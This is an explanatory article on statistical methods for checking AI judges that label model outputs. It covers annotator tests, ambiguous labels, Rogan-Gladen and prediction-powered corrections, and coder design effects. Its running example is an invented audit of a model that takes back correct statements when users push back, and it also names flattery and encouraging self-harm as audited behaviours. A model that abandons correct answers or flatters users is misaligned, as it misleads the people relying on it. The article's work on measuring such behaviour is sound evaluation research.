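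The test also needs a reasonable number of labels from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated ten pairs of texts, far too few to test the judge against each person separately. The paper instead used the average advantage probability, another measure from Calderon and colleagues, which is the average share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person left out. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers a version of the test that doesn't require knowing who gave which label, so an auditor can use it on datasets that record only the labels.

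*AltRA-Test* also distinguishes between a judge that is good enough to replace a person and one that is indistinguishable from a person. A judge that is better than the people should pass a replacement test, but it can fail an indistinguishability test because it differs from them. The "human-like" range in *Judge's Verdict* has this drawback, since a judge can fall outside it by agreeing with people too well.

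### A judge that never flags anything

The alternative annotator test can mislead when the behaviour is rare. Suppose three people label 100 transcripts from the invented audit, 5 of which contain a retraction, and all three label every transcript correctly. A program that never flags a retraction ties with each person on the 95 transcripts without one and loses on the other 5.

The program did at least as well as each person on 95% of the transcripts, and each person did at least as well as the program on 100%. The difference is 0.05 and s is 0.219. With an allowance of 0.1, t is (0.05 − 0.10) ÷ 0.0219, or −2.28, and the p-value is 0.012 against each of the three people. This is below the corrected limit of 0.027, so the program counts as beating all three and passes.

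The hypothetical judge would typically miss one of the 5 retractions and wrongly flag about 5 of the other 95 transcripts, making about 6 errors in total.

| | Transcripts lost | Allowance 0.1 | Allowance 0.15 | Allowance 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that never flags | 5 | Passes (p = 0.012) | Passes | Passes |
| Invented judge | 6 | Fails (p = 0.049) | Passes | Passes |

At the strictest allowance Calderon and colleagues recommend, the useless program passes and the useful judge fails. The average advantage probability also wrongly ranks the program above the judge, 0.95 to 0.94.

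A random sample of 100 transcripts won't always contain exactly 5 retractions, and if it contains 6 or more, the program fails at an allowance of 0.1. It would still pass in about 62% of samples at that allowance, about 97% at 0.15 and practically all at 0.2. A larger sample makes the problem worse by making the program more likely to pass, because it still loses on 5% of transcripts, which is below every recommended allowance.

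Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the flaw in an appendix, using the news summaries as an example. Experts had rated factual consistency from 1 to 5, and the majority rating was 5 for 89% of the summaries. They point out that a model that always answered 5 would pass. Something similar may have happened with Mistral 7B, a small open model that gave mostly 5s. It was the only model to do so with plain instructions, and its advantage probability for consistency was 0.87, compared with around 0.45 for the others. Yet across all the summary ratings, its scores correlated only 0.12 with the experts'.

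Their remedy is to weight each item by 1 divided by the share of items with the same majority label. In the 100 transcripts, each retraction gets a weight of 100 ÷ 5, or 20, and every other transcript gets 100 ÷ 95, or about 1.05, so the 5 retractions together count as much as the other 95 transcripts. The program loses on all the retractions, so it trails each person by 0.50 and fails at any sensible allowance. The judge loses on one retraction and 5 other transcripts, so it trails by (20 + 5.3) ÷ 200, or 0.13.

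When the human labels are correct, this weighted gap is the average of the judge's two error rates, or (1 − J) ÷ 2, where J is Youden's J. Given enough data, a judge therefore passes at an allowance of 0.2 if its J is above 0.6, at 0.15 if it is above 0.7, and at 0.1 if it is above 0.8. The invented judge has a J of 0.75. Unlike the unweighted test, this test doesn't get easier as the behaviour gets rarer.

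However, the weighting makes half of the result depend on 5 transcripts. The 100 transcripts carry as much information as 19 equally weighted ones, by the formula that Calderon and colleagues give. The judge's gap of 0.13 is below an allowance of 0.2, but the p-value is 0.17, so the judge fails for lack of evidence. With 400 random transcripts, 20 of them retractions, it would narrowly pass. The advice to label 50 to 100 items therefore doesn't apply to rare behaviours.

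Three people may also be too few, because when one is left out and the other two disagree, there is no majority label to base the weight on. Adding a fourth person solves this.

### When more than one label is reasonable

Some readers would call a reply such as "You may have a point" a retraction, others wouldn't, and many would accept either label. Such replies don't fit our assumption so far, that each transcript has one correct label that people might miss.

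*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how such cases affect tests of judges. Human labellers usually have to choose one label, which the researchers call a forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which each person marks every label they consider reasonable.

Suppose ten people read the "You may have a point" transcript. Two accept only "retraction", three accept only "no retraction", and five accept both. In a forced choice, the vote is 8 to 2 against a retraction if the five who accept both all choose "no retraction", and 7 to 3 in favour if they all choose "retraction". Neither count shows that half of the people would have accepted both labels. With response sets, the auditor learns that 7 of the 10 accept "retraction" and 8 accept "no retraction".

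This can lead an auditor to pick the wrong judge. For example, an auditor might have 200 transcripts, of which 20 are clear retractions, 140 are clearly not, and 40 could reasonably be read either way. The human coders all recognise both readings of those 40 but choose "no retraction" when forced to pick one. Judge A never identifies the "retraction" reading and answers "no retraction" to all 40. Judge B also identifies both readings but answers "retraction" when forced to pick one.

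When only one label is allowed, Judge A matches the human coders on all 200 transcripts and Judge B on only 160, so the usual method selects Judge A. But if the audit is meant to count every reply that a reasonable reader could take as a retraction, the human figure is 60 out of 200, or 30%. When the judges can mark both labels, Judge B also gives 30%, while Judge A gives 10%.

For response sets, Guerdan and colleagues recommend measuring the squared difference between the share of people who accept each label and the share of repeated runs in which the judge accepts it. In the example with ten people, the shares are 0.7 for "retraction" and 0.8 for "no retraction". If the judge accepts "retraction" in 0.9 of its runs and "no retraction" in 0.6, the error for that transcript is 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08. The judge's score is the average error over all transcripts, and lower is better.

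The auditor must also decide what share of people have to accept a label before it counts. The "You may have a point" transcript counts as a retraction at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%, because 70% of people accept that label. The right threshold depends on whether the audit is looking for possible problems or only for undisputed ones, so the auditor can't derive it from a statistic.

### How much the choice of method matters

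An earlier draft of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected using response sets. The published version covers nine models and 11 tasks, including toxicity, and Guerdan and colleagues now put the loss at up to 31%. In an example on Guerdan's code page for the study, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth on forced choices.

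Performance here means how well a judge does the task an auditor gives it, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how common a behaviour is. In one case, judges rated whether summaries were fluent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a standard measure of agreement. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo for that reason would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

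The 31% is the largest loss, and it depends on an assumption about what response sets people would have given, because the datasets contained only their forced choices. The researchers varied the probability that a person who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They based the range on the judges, which they could ask for both forced choices and response sets. For fluency, this probability ran from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another.

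The variation between models is solid evidence that judges resolve doubtful cases differently. How people resolve them is less certain, and a study that asked the same people both ways would be a better test of the 31%. Still, selecting judges by kappa or the other single-label measures led to worse choices even when the researchers assumed that few people would have accepted a second label.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend first trying to remove the ambiguity by adding a "maybe" label and telling people exactly when to use it. DeBell's similar remedy for the ANES knowledge questions was a separate code for partly correct answers. In the invented audit, the auditor could add a label for replies that make some concession without taking the statement back.

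When no such label will do, they recommend response sets, in which the coder marks every reasonable label. An auditor who already has forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items, then use these to estimate the response sets for the rest. For a yes-or-no question, marking every reasonable label may be less work than struggling to choose one, although there is little research on this.

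### Settling disagreements or keeping them

Survey researchers usually settle disagreements between coders. ANES's coders, for example, discuss their codes and agree on one. This makes sense because the respondent meant something by the answer. If two coders read "nobody will know how to do anything" differently, at least one of them has probably misunderstood the respondent.

Some labels for AI outputs have only one correct value. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, had at least two people decide whether each of 300 answers matched a reference answer, and a third person settled disagreements. An answer can't reasonably be both correct and incorrect when there is a reference answer, so keeping the disagreements would mostly preserve errors.

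The way disagreements are settled can change the result. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counted an error only if two people had independently flagged it. Suppose two people each catch 90% of the 500 retractions in the invented audit and wrongly flag 2% of the other 9,500 transcripts, with independent mistakes. The reference labels would contain about 409 retractions (4.1%) if both people had to flag a transcript, and about 871 (8.7%) if one flag were enough. The true rate is 5%, but under the one-flag rule the judge's inflated 8.75% would look almost perfect. Discussing each disputed transcript takes longer than applying either rule, but it can correct both kinds of mistake.

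People often disagree about toxicity because their experiences and views differ. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people's ratings of online comments varied with whether they had experienced harassment, whether they belonged to a group that is often harassed, and what they thought about filtering online speech. A person who finds a comment threatening because they have received real threats hasn't misread it. If eight of ten people call the comment harmless and the reference label is decided by majority vote, the label omits the other two people's view, and anyone checking the judge against it will count a flag as a false alarm.

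The alternative annotator test has the same bias towards the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the best judge by their measure is one that always predicts the majority label. For subjective tasks, they suggest giving more weight to transcripts that at least one person flagged, or to labellers from minority groups. These changes are sensible, but the auditor has to choose the weights, and that choice can change which judge scores best.

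An auditor can often find out why people disagree by showing them the disputed passage again and asking for their reasons. If someone says they overlooked a sentence, the disagreement came from a mistake and the auditor should resolve it. If two people understood the rule differently, the codebook needs rewriting. If they understand the passage and the rule in the same way and still disagree, the auditor should keep the disagreement as information about how different readers see the reply.

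| Behaviour | Likely reason for disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a wrong answer to a sum | Someone made a mistake | Settle |
| Inventing a source | Someone didn't check thoroughly | Settle, after looking for the source |
| Taking back a correct statement | Someone missed it, or the reply is half a retraction | Settle clear cases and add a label for partial retractions |
| Flattery | Readers differ on where politeness ends | Keep |
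| Toxic or demeaning language | Readers have different experiences | Keep, and record which groups object |
| Encouraging self-harm | Someone missed a hint, or the hint is ambiguous | Settle slips, keep the rest and have a specialist review every flag |

An auditor who keeps the disagreements can report more than one rate. For example, if ten people label each reply in a sample for flattery, the auditor might find that 6% of the replies are flagged by at least five people and 15% by at least two. Both rates are useful to a developer, and the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the reader. But this takes more labels per reply than most audits collect. With only two people, a split could mean that readers in general are evenly divided or that one of the two has an unusual view.

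## How do a judge's errors distort the reported rate of a behaviour?

An audit usually calculates its reported rate from the judge's labels on the full set, so the judge's errors affect that rate regardless of how people settle the labels in their sample.

### The flagged rate

The judge's flags consist of the true cases it catches and the false alarms it adds:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

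In the invented audit, this is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0875. The judge reports 8.75% when the truth is 5%.

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so the same equation can also take this form:

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + J × prevalence

The hypothetical judge has a J of 0.75. It reports a 5% retraction rate for a model that never retracts a correct statement, and each percentage point increase in the true rate raises the reported rate by only 0.75 points.

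| True rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.75% |
| 5% | 8.75% |
| 20% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 42.5% |

This judge overstates true rates below 20% and understates those above it. At exactly 20%, the misses and false alarms cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the reported rate is right only when the true rate equals the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates, which here is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%.

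Labelling more transcripts with the same judge doesn't correct this distortion. With 10,000 transcripts, the usual 95% confidence interval around 8.75% runs from 8.2% to 9.3%, and a larger set would only narrow it around the wrong rate. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, intervals calculated this way almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors cancelled.

The equation also limits how high the false-alarm rate can be when the reported rate is very low. Sharma and colleagues reported a rate of 0.076% for severe conversations. Their false-alarm rate can't have been much higher than that, because false alarms alone would then have produced more flags than they found. But it could have been 0.04%, in which case more than half of the flags would be wrong.

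### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the equation for prevalence gives a correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented audit, the corrected rate is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.75 = 0.0375 ÷ 0.75 = 5%. The numerator removes the 5 percentage points that the judge would report even if there were no retractions. Dividing by J then corrects for the real retractions the judge misses.

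The correction can't account for missed cases when the judge flags nothing, because it then gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

The correction also depends on using error rates that are right for the texts being judged. Sensitivity is an average over easy and hard cases, so it changes when the mix of cases changes. In the earlier example, the new model version gives in just as often but more politely, and the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.35 and its flagged rate from 8.75% to 6.5%. An auditor who corrects the 6.5% with the old error rates gets (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 2%. The true rate is still 5%, so the corrected figures show a bigger false improvement than the raw ones.

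*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem when an auditor estimates error rates from conveniently available labelled texts. If the posts that reach the most people are also the hardest to classify, error rates from an ordinary test set will be wrong for a measure that weights posts by their reach.

Researchers sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates also apply to kinds of cases missing from the test set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find similar pairs among 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviewers of scientific papers. Its test set of 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, but contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper applies the correction to such pairs and describes the assumption as plausible but untested.

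### Choosing a judge by Youden's J

Developers often care less about one model's rate than about which of two models behaves better. When the judge's error rates are the same for both, the false-alarm term cancels out of the comparison:

difference in flagged rates = J × true difference

If one model takes back its correct statements in 5% of transcripts and another does so in 9%, the invented judge reports rates of 8.75% and 11.75%. The judge's errors reduce the measured difference between the models from 4 percentage points to 3.

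In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that developers should choose the judge with the highest J. They prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because it looks like ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. The invented judge's balanced accuracy is 0.875.

Collot and colleagues reject kappa, pi and alpha for this purpose because these coefficients change with prevalence and measure consistency between two coders rather than whether the judge is right. They also consider correcting for chance irrelevant once the true labels are known.

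They illustrate the choice with two real judges of safety violations, tested on 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 (8.3%) were violations.

| | More sensitive judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The stricter judge scores higher on accuracy, F1 and kappa (0.42 against 0.38). The more sensitive judge scores higher on J and balanced accuracy, and Collot and colleagues consider it the correct choice.

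They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, defining the best judge as the one that most reliably put five models in the right order. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best one 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

The simulation is weaker evidence than it looks. It didn't include kappa or alpha, so it doesn't test the claim about agreement coefficients. It also drew each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than guessing. A real auditor is more likely to be choosing between decent judges with different strengths, like the two in the table.

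### Signal and noise

J measures how much of a true difference remains in the flagged rates. But whether an auditor can detect that difference also depends on how much the flagged rates vary by chance from one sample to the next, and this variation is usually larger when the judge flags more transcripts.

If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the standard deviation of a single label is √(flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate)). Dividing J by this standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio. Collot and colleagues don't calculate this ratio, but we can do so from their published counts.

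The more sensitive judge flags 196 of the 1,000 responses, so the standard deviation is 0.397 and the ratio is 0.614 ÷ 0.397, or about 1.55. The stricter judge flags 116, so the standard deviation is 0.320 and the ratio is 0.491 ÷ 0.320, or about 1.53. The more sensitive judge preserves 25% more of the true difference, but its standard deviation is 24% larger, so the two judges are nearly equal on this ratio.

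Which judge is better then depends on how common violations are. If violations occurred in 1% of responses and both judges kept their error rates, detecting the same difference would take about 11% more responses with the more sensitive judge than with the stricter one. At 30%, it would take about 22% more with the stricter judge.

J is a worse guide in another of the paper's examples. Of 200 true cases among 1,000 responses, the first judge catches 50 and raises 20 false alarms, while the second catches 40 and raises none. The first judge has the higher J, 0.225 to 0.20, but the lower ratio, 0.88 to 1.02, so it would need about a third more responses to detect the same difference. Choosing by kappa would also lead to the wrong judge, by a narrow 0.30 to 0.29.

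So a judge with a higher J doesn't necessarily detect differences better. At a given prevalence, the ratio ranks judges in the same order as the plain correlation between the judge's labels and the reference labels. An auditor with a limited number of transcripts should compare judges by that correlation, at the prevalence expected in the audit. J matters more when there are many transcripts, because sampling noise is then small.

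### The reference labels come from coders too

Both J and the Rogan-Gladen correction treat the human labels as correct, but those labels also come from coders, who may be inaccurate.

Suppose the two careless coders from the previous section, who miss 30% of retractions and wrongly flag 4% of other transcripts, produce the reference labels for the invented audit. Each would report a rate of 7.3%. Measured against either coder's labels, the judge's sensitivity appears to be 0.41 instead of 0.80, and its specificity 0.94 instead of 0.95. With these figures, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a corrected rate that is also 7.3%.

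The correction estimates the rate that the coders who produced the reference labels would have reported if they had read everything. This replaces the judge's errors with the coders' errors, so the corrected rate may not be the true rate. Where several labels are defensible, there may be no single true rate.

An auditor can't detect this problem from J but can detect it by comparing the two coders, whose kappa is only 0.31. Auditors therefore need agreement coefficients for the human coders and error rates for the judge. Collot and colleagues are right that kappa is a poor way to choose a judge, but auditors still need to show that the human labels are reliable.

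### How uncertain is a corrected rate?

An auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample, and this adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues include it in their confidence interval, which rests on this standard error:

standard error = √[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − x)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + x² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ J

Here f is the flagged rate and x the corrected rate. Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of transcripts that only the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labelled transcripts without and with the behaviour. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Lee and colleagues also adjust the counts slightly to improve the interval in small samples, for example by adding one hit and one miss to the sensitivity estimate. In their simulation, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of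 the time.

Suppose people label 400 random transcripts from the invented audit and find 20 retractions. The judge catches 16 of these and wrongly flags 19 of the other 380 transcripts. It also flags 840 of the 9,600 transcripts that people didn't label. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an estimated retraction rate of 5%, with an interval from 1.8% to 8.4%.

About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. Only about 6% comes from the limited number of transcripts that only the judge labelled, so running the judge on a million more would hardly narrow the interval.

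A simpler option is to ignore the judge and use only the human labels. The people found 20 retractions in 400 transcripts, or 5%, with an interval from 2.9% to 7.1%. In this case, the auditor's estimate is more precise without the judge's 10,000 labels.

Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than the human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 0.85 on both when half of the texts show the behaviour, and about 0.96 when 5% do. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

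### Correcting with labels from the texts being studied

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the same 400 human labels to correct the judge's rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It finds the gap between the judge's rate and the human rate in the sample, then subtracts that gap from the judge's rate in the other transcripts. In the sample, the judge flagged 35 transcripts (8.75%) and the people flagged 20 (5%), a gap of 3.75 points. The judge also flagged 8.75% of the other 9,600 transcripts, so the estimate is 8.75% − 3.75%, or 5%.

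An improved version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and uses the judge to correct for an unlucky sample:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the rest − judge's rate in the sample)

The number λ (lambda) controls how much weight the judge's labels get. At 0, the estimate is the human rate alone, and at 1 it is the ordinary PPI estimate. In the invented audit, the estimate is most precise when λ is about 0.43. If the judge had flagged 10% of the sample but only 8.75% of the rest, the sample would probably contain a higher share of retractions by chance, and PPI++ would lower the human rate by 0.43 × 1.25, or about half a percentage point.

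| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 8.75% | 8.2% to 9.3% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5% | 1.8% to 8.4% |
| PPI | 5% | 2.6% to 7.4% |
| 400 human labels alone | 5% | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| PPI++ | 5% | 3.2% to 6.8% |

The narrowest interval is the only one that doesn't contain the true rate. Of the others, only PPI++ gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone. It is as precise as about 590 human labels would be, so with the judge's labels the auditor can read about 190 fewer transcripts for the same precision. The size of this reduction depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, which is about a third here.

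In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method beats PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using the votes on a tenth of the comparisons as the human labels. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is nearly useless for a number between 0 and 100%, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++.

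The judges contributed little even to the PPI++ result, because their J was between 0.14 and 0.46. Each tenth contained only 41 to 49 votes, and by the standard formula, counting those votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide.

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the human labels come from texts other than the ones being audited. Suppose an auditor measures the 3.75-point gap on the model with a 5% rate, then applies it to a model with a 20% rate. The judge reports the correct 20% for the second model, but PPI subtracts the gap and gives 16.25%. Rogan-Gladen gives (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 20%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models even though the prevalence differs. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

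Rogan-Gladen requires the judge's error rates to stay the same from one set of texts to another. PPI doesn't, but it requires human labels on a random sample of the texts being studied. PPI++ is the safer default because an auditor can guarantee a random sample but not stable error rates.

### When the question is more than one rate

An auditor may also want to know when the behaviour is more common, such as whether the model retracts more often when the user is angry. The judge's errors can create such a pattern where none exists, as in the earlier example of the people who moved house because they were lonely. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) gives a simulated example in which 90% of the automated labels were right, but 95% confidence intervals from a regression on those labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

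Their remedy, *design-based supervised learning*, gives every text a corrected value to use in place of the judge's label. A statistical model first predicts the human label from the judge's label and other facts about the text. For texts that nobody read, the prediction is the value. For texts that people read, the value is

prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ probability of selection

If people read a random 400 of 10,000 transcripts, each transcript has a 0.04 probability of selection. For a transcript that the judge flagged, the prediction might be 0.46, since about 46% of its flags are right. If people read the transcript and find a retraction, its corrected value is 0.46 + 0.54 ÷ 0.04, or about 14. If they find none, it is about −11. These values don't make sense as labels for single transcripts, but each transcript that people read stands in for 25, and over the whole set the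 large corrections cancel the errors in the predictions. The auditor can use the corrected values in a regression on the user's anger, or average them to get the overall rate.

The method works even if the judge is badly biased, though a better judge makes the result more precise. The auditor has to know each transcript's probability of being selected for human reading, and none can be zero. The probabilities can differ, so people can read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the rest, as long as the auditor sets the probabilities in advance.

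Egami and colleagues assume that the human labels are correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, drop that assumption. Coders label a random sample, and an expert decides the final label for a random part of it. The expert's labels correct the coders' labels, which correct the judge's. In experiments where the coders' labels were informative, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone.

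The expert can concentrate on texts the coders disagreed about but must also check some they agreed on. Otherwise, mistakes the coders share, like the one about Tony Blair, would go undetected. Even then, as Chew and Williams acknowledge, the method only estimates what the expert would have said about every text.

### Reusing one set of human labels for several models

Measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every model it audits reduces the need for expensive human labels. Collot and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates are the same for all the models it compares, but acknowledge that this assumption fails if, for example, the judge favours models related to it.

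Suppose two models both take back correct statements in 5% of transcripts, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for the first model but 0.93 for the second, perhaps because the second apologises more often without retracting anything and the judge misclassifies some of these apologies as retractions. The judge flags 8.75% of the first model's transcripts and 10.65% of the second's.

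An auditor who measured the judge's error rates only on the first model uses them to correct the figures for both. The corrected rate is 5% for the first model and (0.1065 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 7.5%, for the apologetic one. The true rates are identical, but the corrected rates differ by about 2.5 points, more than the 1.9 points between the raw flag rates. With 10,000 transcripts from each model and the 400 human labels from before, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1.3 to 3.8 points, so the auditor would confidently report a difference that doesn't exist.

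The judge's errors can also reverse the ranking of the two models. If the apologetic model's true rate were 3%, it would be the better model, but it would look worse because the judge would flag 9.2% of its transcripts and the corrected rate would be 5.6%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key, so human error did not affect them. Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct the results for both models.

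On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen.

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

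With shared error rates, both estimates had the wrong sign, and their 95% intervals excluded zero. The corrected results were worse than the raw ones. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful. With Mistral Large, the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

PPI++ correctly identified which model led but estimated the lead at about three times its true size. The interval excluded the true lead when Mistral Large was the judge and barely included it when Gemma 4 31B was. Fiedler attributes the error to the poor judges, whose J for Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09 and 0.18. Part of it may be chance, because PPI++ relies mainly on the true labels when the judge is poor, and the study used a single random split of the questions.

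Biology was an extreme case, and the judges' much higher J for Qwen's answers (0.38 and 0.53) was a clear warning. The maths questions are more worrying because there was no such warning. The true gap in accuracy between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the difference in J between them was within the margin of error for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ put it behind by less than one point, with intervals that included the true gap.

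Fiedler derives a formula for the bias when an auditor borrows error rates from another model:

bias = [prevalence × difference in sensitivity − (1 − prevalence) × difference in specificity] ÷ J

The prevalence is that of the model being corrected, the differences are the judge's error rates on that model minus the borrowed rates, and J is calculated from the borrowed rates. For the apologetic model, the bias is 0.95 × 0.02 ÷ 0.75, or 2.5 percentage points. A low J increases the bias from any mismatch in error rates, which is a good reason to prefer a judge with a high J even if another judge's flags are less noisy.

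The paper recommends checking whether J differs between the models before applying the same correction to both, but that check isn't enough for a rare behaviour. If the judge's sensitivity for the apologetic model were 0.82 instead of 0.80, J would be 0.75 for both models, yet the false difference would grow slightly, to 2.7 points. When only 5% of transcripts show the behaviour, a change in specificity shifts the reported rate nineteen times as much as an equal change in sensitivity, so the auditor should compare the specificities directly.

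Either check requires human labels for outputs from every audited model, which removes much of the saving from sharing error rates. Fiedler suggests that auditors can share error rates in later audits once they have shown that the rates are stable for a particular judge and set of models. They would need to repeat the check for a new version of any of those models. An auditor who has human labels for a random sample of each model's outputs can use PPI++ without assuming that the error rates match.

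## What changes when the coders are language models?

If a single model judges a set of 10,000 transcripts, its habits affect all of them, whereas if five people split the set evenly, each person's habits affect only 2,000. Survey offices also give each coder thousands of answers, so long before language models existed, survey statisticians had worked out how much error a coder's habits can add.

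### One coder's errors go together

Errors that come from a coder's habits, which statisticians call correlated errors, don't cancel out over many answers the way random slips do. In *A Study of Coder Variability*, Kalton and Stowell (1979) measured these errors by having six professional coders code answers to six survey questions. The correlations were generally small, but Kalton and Stowell warned that even small ones can make survey results much less precise.

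The coder design effect is the factor by which correlated errors increase the variance of a survey percentage:

coder design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)(1 − r)

Here m is the average number of texts per coder, and r is the reliability of the code, often the share of paired comparisons in which coders agree. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Appendix C (Coder Design Effect)* defines ρ (rho) as the variance between coders divided by the total variance. If all the coders use a code equally often on comparable texts, ρ is 0. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

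Sturgis (2004), in *The Effect of Coding Error on Time Use Surveys Estimates*, applied the formula to a British survey from 2000. Respondents had described in diaries, in their own words, what they did in every ten-minute slot of a day. Seven coders handled more than 21,000 diaries, or about 3,000 each. To measure reliability, five of them coded the same 40 diaries. Although they agreed in 94% of paired comparisons across ten broad activities, the design effects ranged from 1.0 to 11.3.

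| Activity | ρ | Reliability | Design effect | Increase in margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care | 0.004 | 97% | 1.3 | 1.2 times |
| Media consumption | 0.013 | 94% | 3.2 | 1.8 times |
| Social life | 0.016 | 79% | 11.3 | 3.4 times |
| Hobbies and games | 0.034 | 90% | 11.3 | 3.4 times |

These are rough estimates, because five coders are too few to estimate precisely how much coders in general differ. For hobbies, the 95% interval for ρ runs from 0.009 to 0.248, which corresponds to a design effect between about 4 and 76. The 40 diaries also weren't a random sample.

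Sturgis recommends hiring more coders. Doubling their number to 14 would halve each coder's workload and, by the formula, cut the design effect for hobbies from 11.3 to about 6.1. That is a bigger gain than the 25 to 30% he mentions.

In the invented audit, suppose ρ is 0.01 and r is 0.8. If five coders label 2,000 transcripts each, the design effect is 1 + 0.01 × 1,999 × 0.2, or about 5. If one coder labels all 10,000, it is about 21. A measured rate of 5% would have a margin of error of ±0.4 percentage points without correlated errors, ±1.0 with five coders and ±2.0 with one. If that one coder labeled a million transcripts, the margin would only fall to ±1.9, because the design effect grows almost as fast as the number of transcripts.

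### Why a lone judge is a harder case

An auditor with only one judge can't estimate ρ, because there is no variation between coders to measure. The 0.01 would have to come from another group of coders, and a value estimated from human coders may not apply to language models.

The formula also treats the coder as a random pick from a pool of possible coders. The ±2.0 describes how much the result would vary if the auditor repeated the audit with a different coder each time. But an auditor who keeps using the same judge gets the same error each time, such as the 3.75 points by which the judge in the invented audit overstates the true rate. This error is a bias, so coding more transcripts doesn't reduce it.

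### Four checks that find different errors

An auditor can test a language model judge by running it again, rewording its prompt, trying another judge or comparing its labels with people's. Papers may report any of these checks as evidence that a judge is reliable, but each check can miss errors that another would find.

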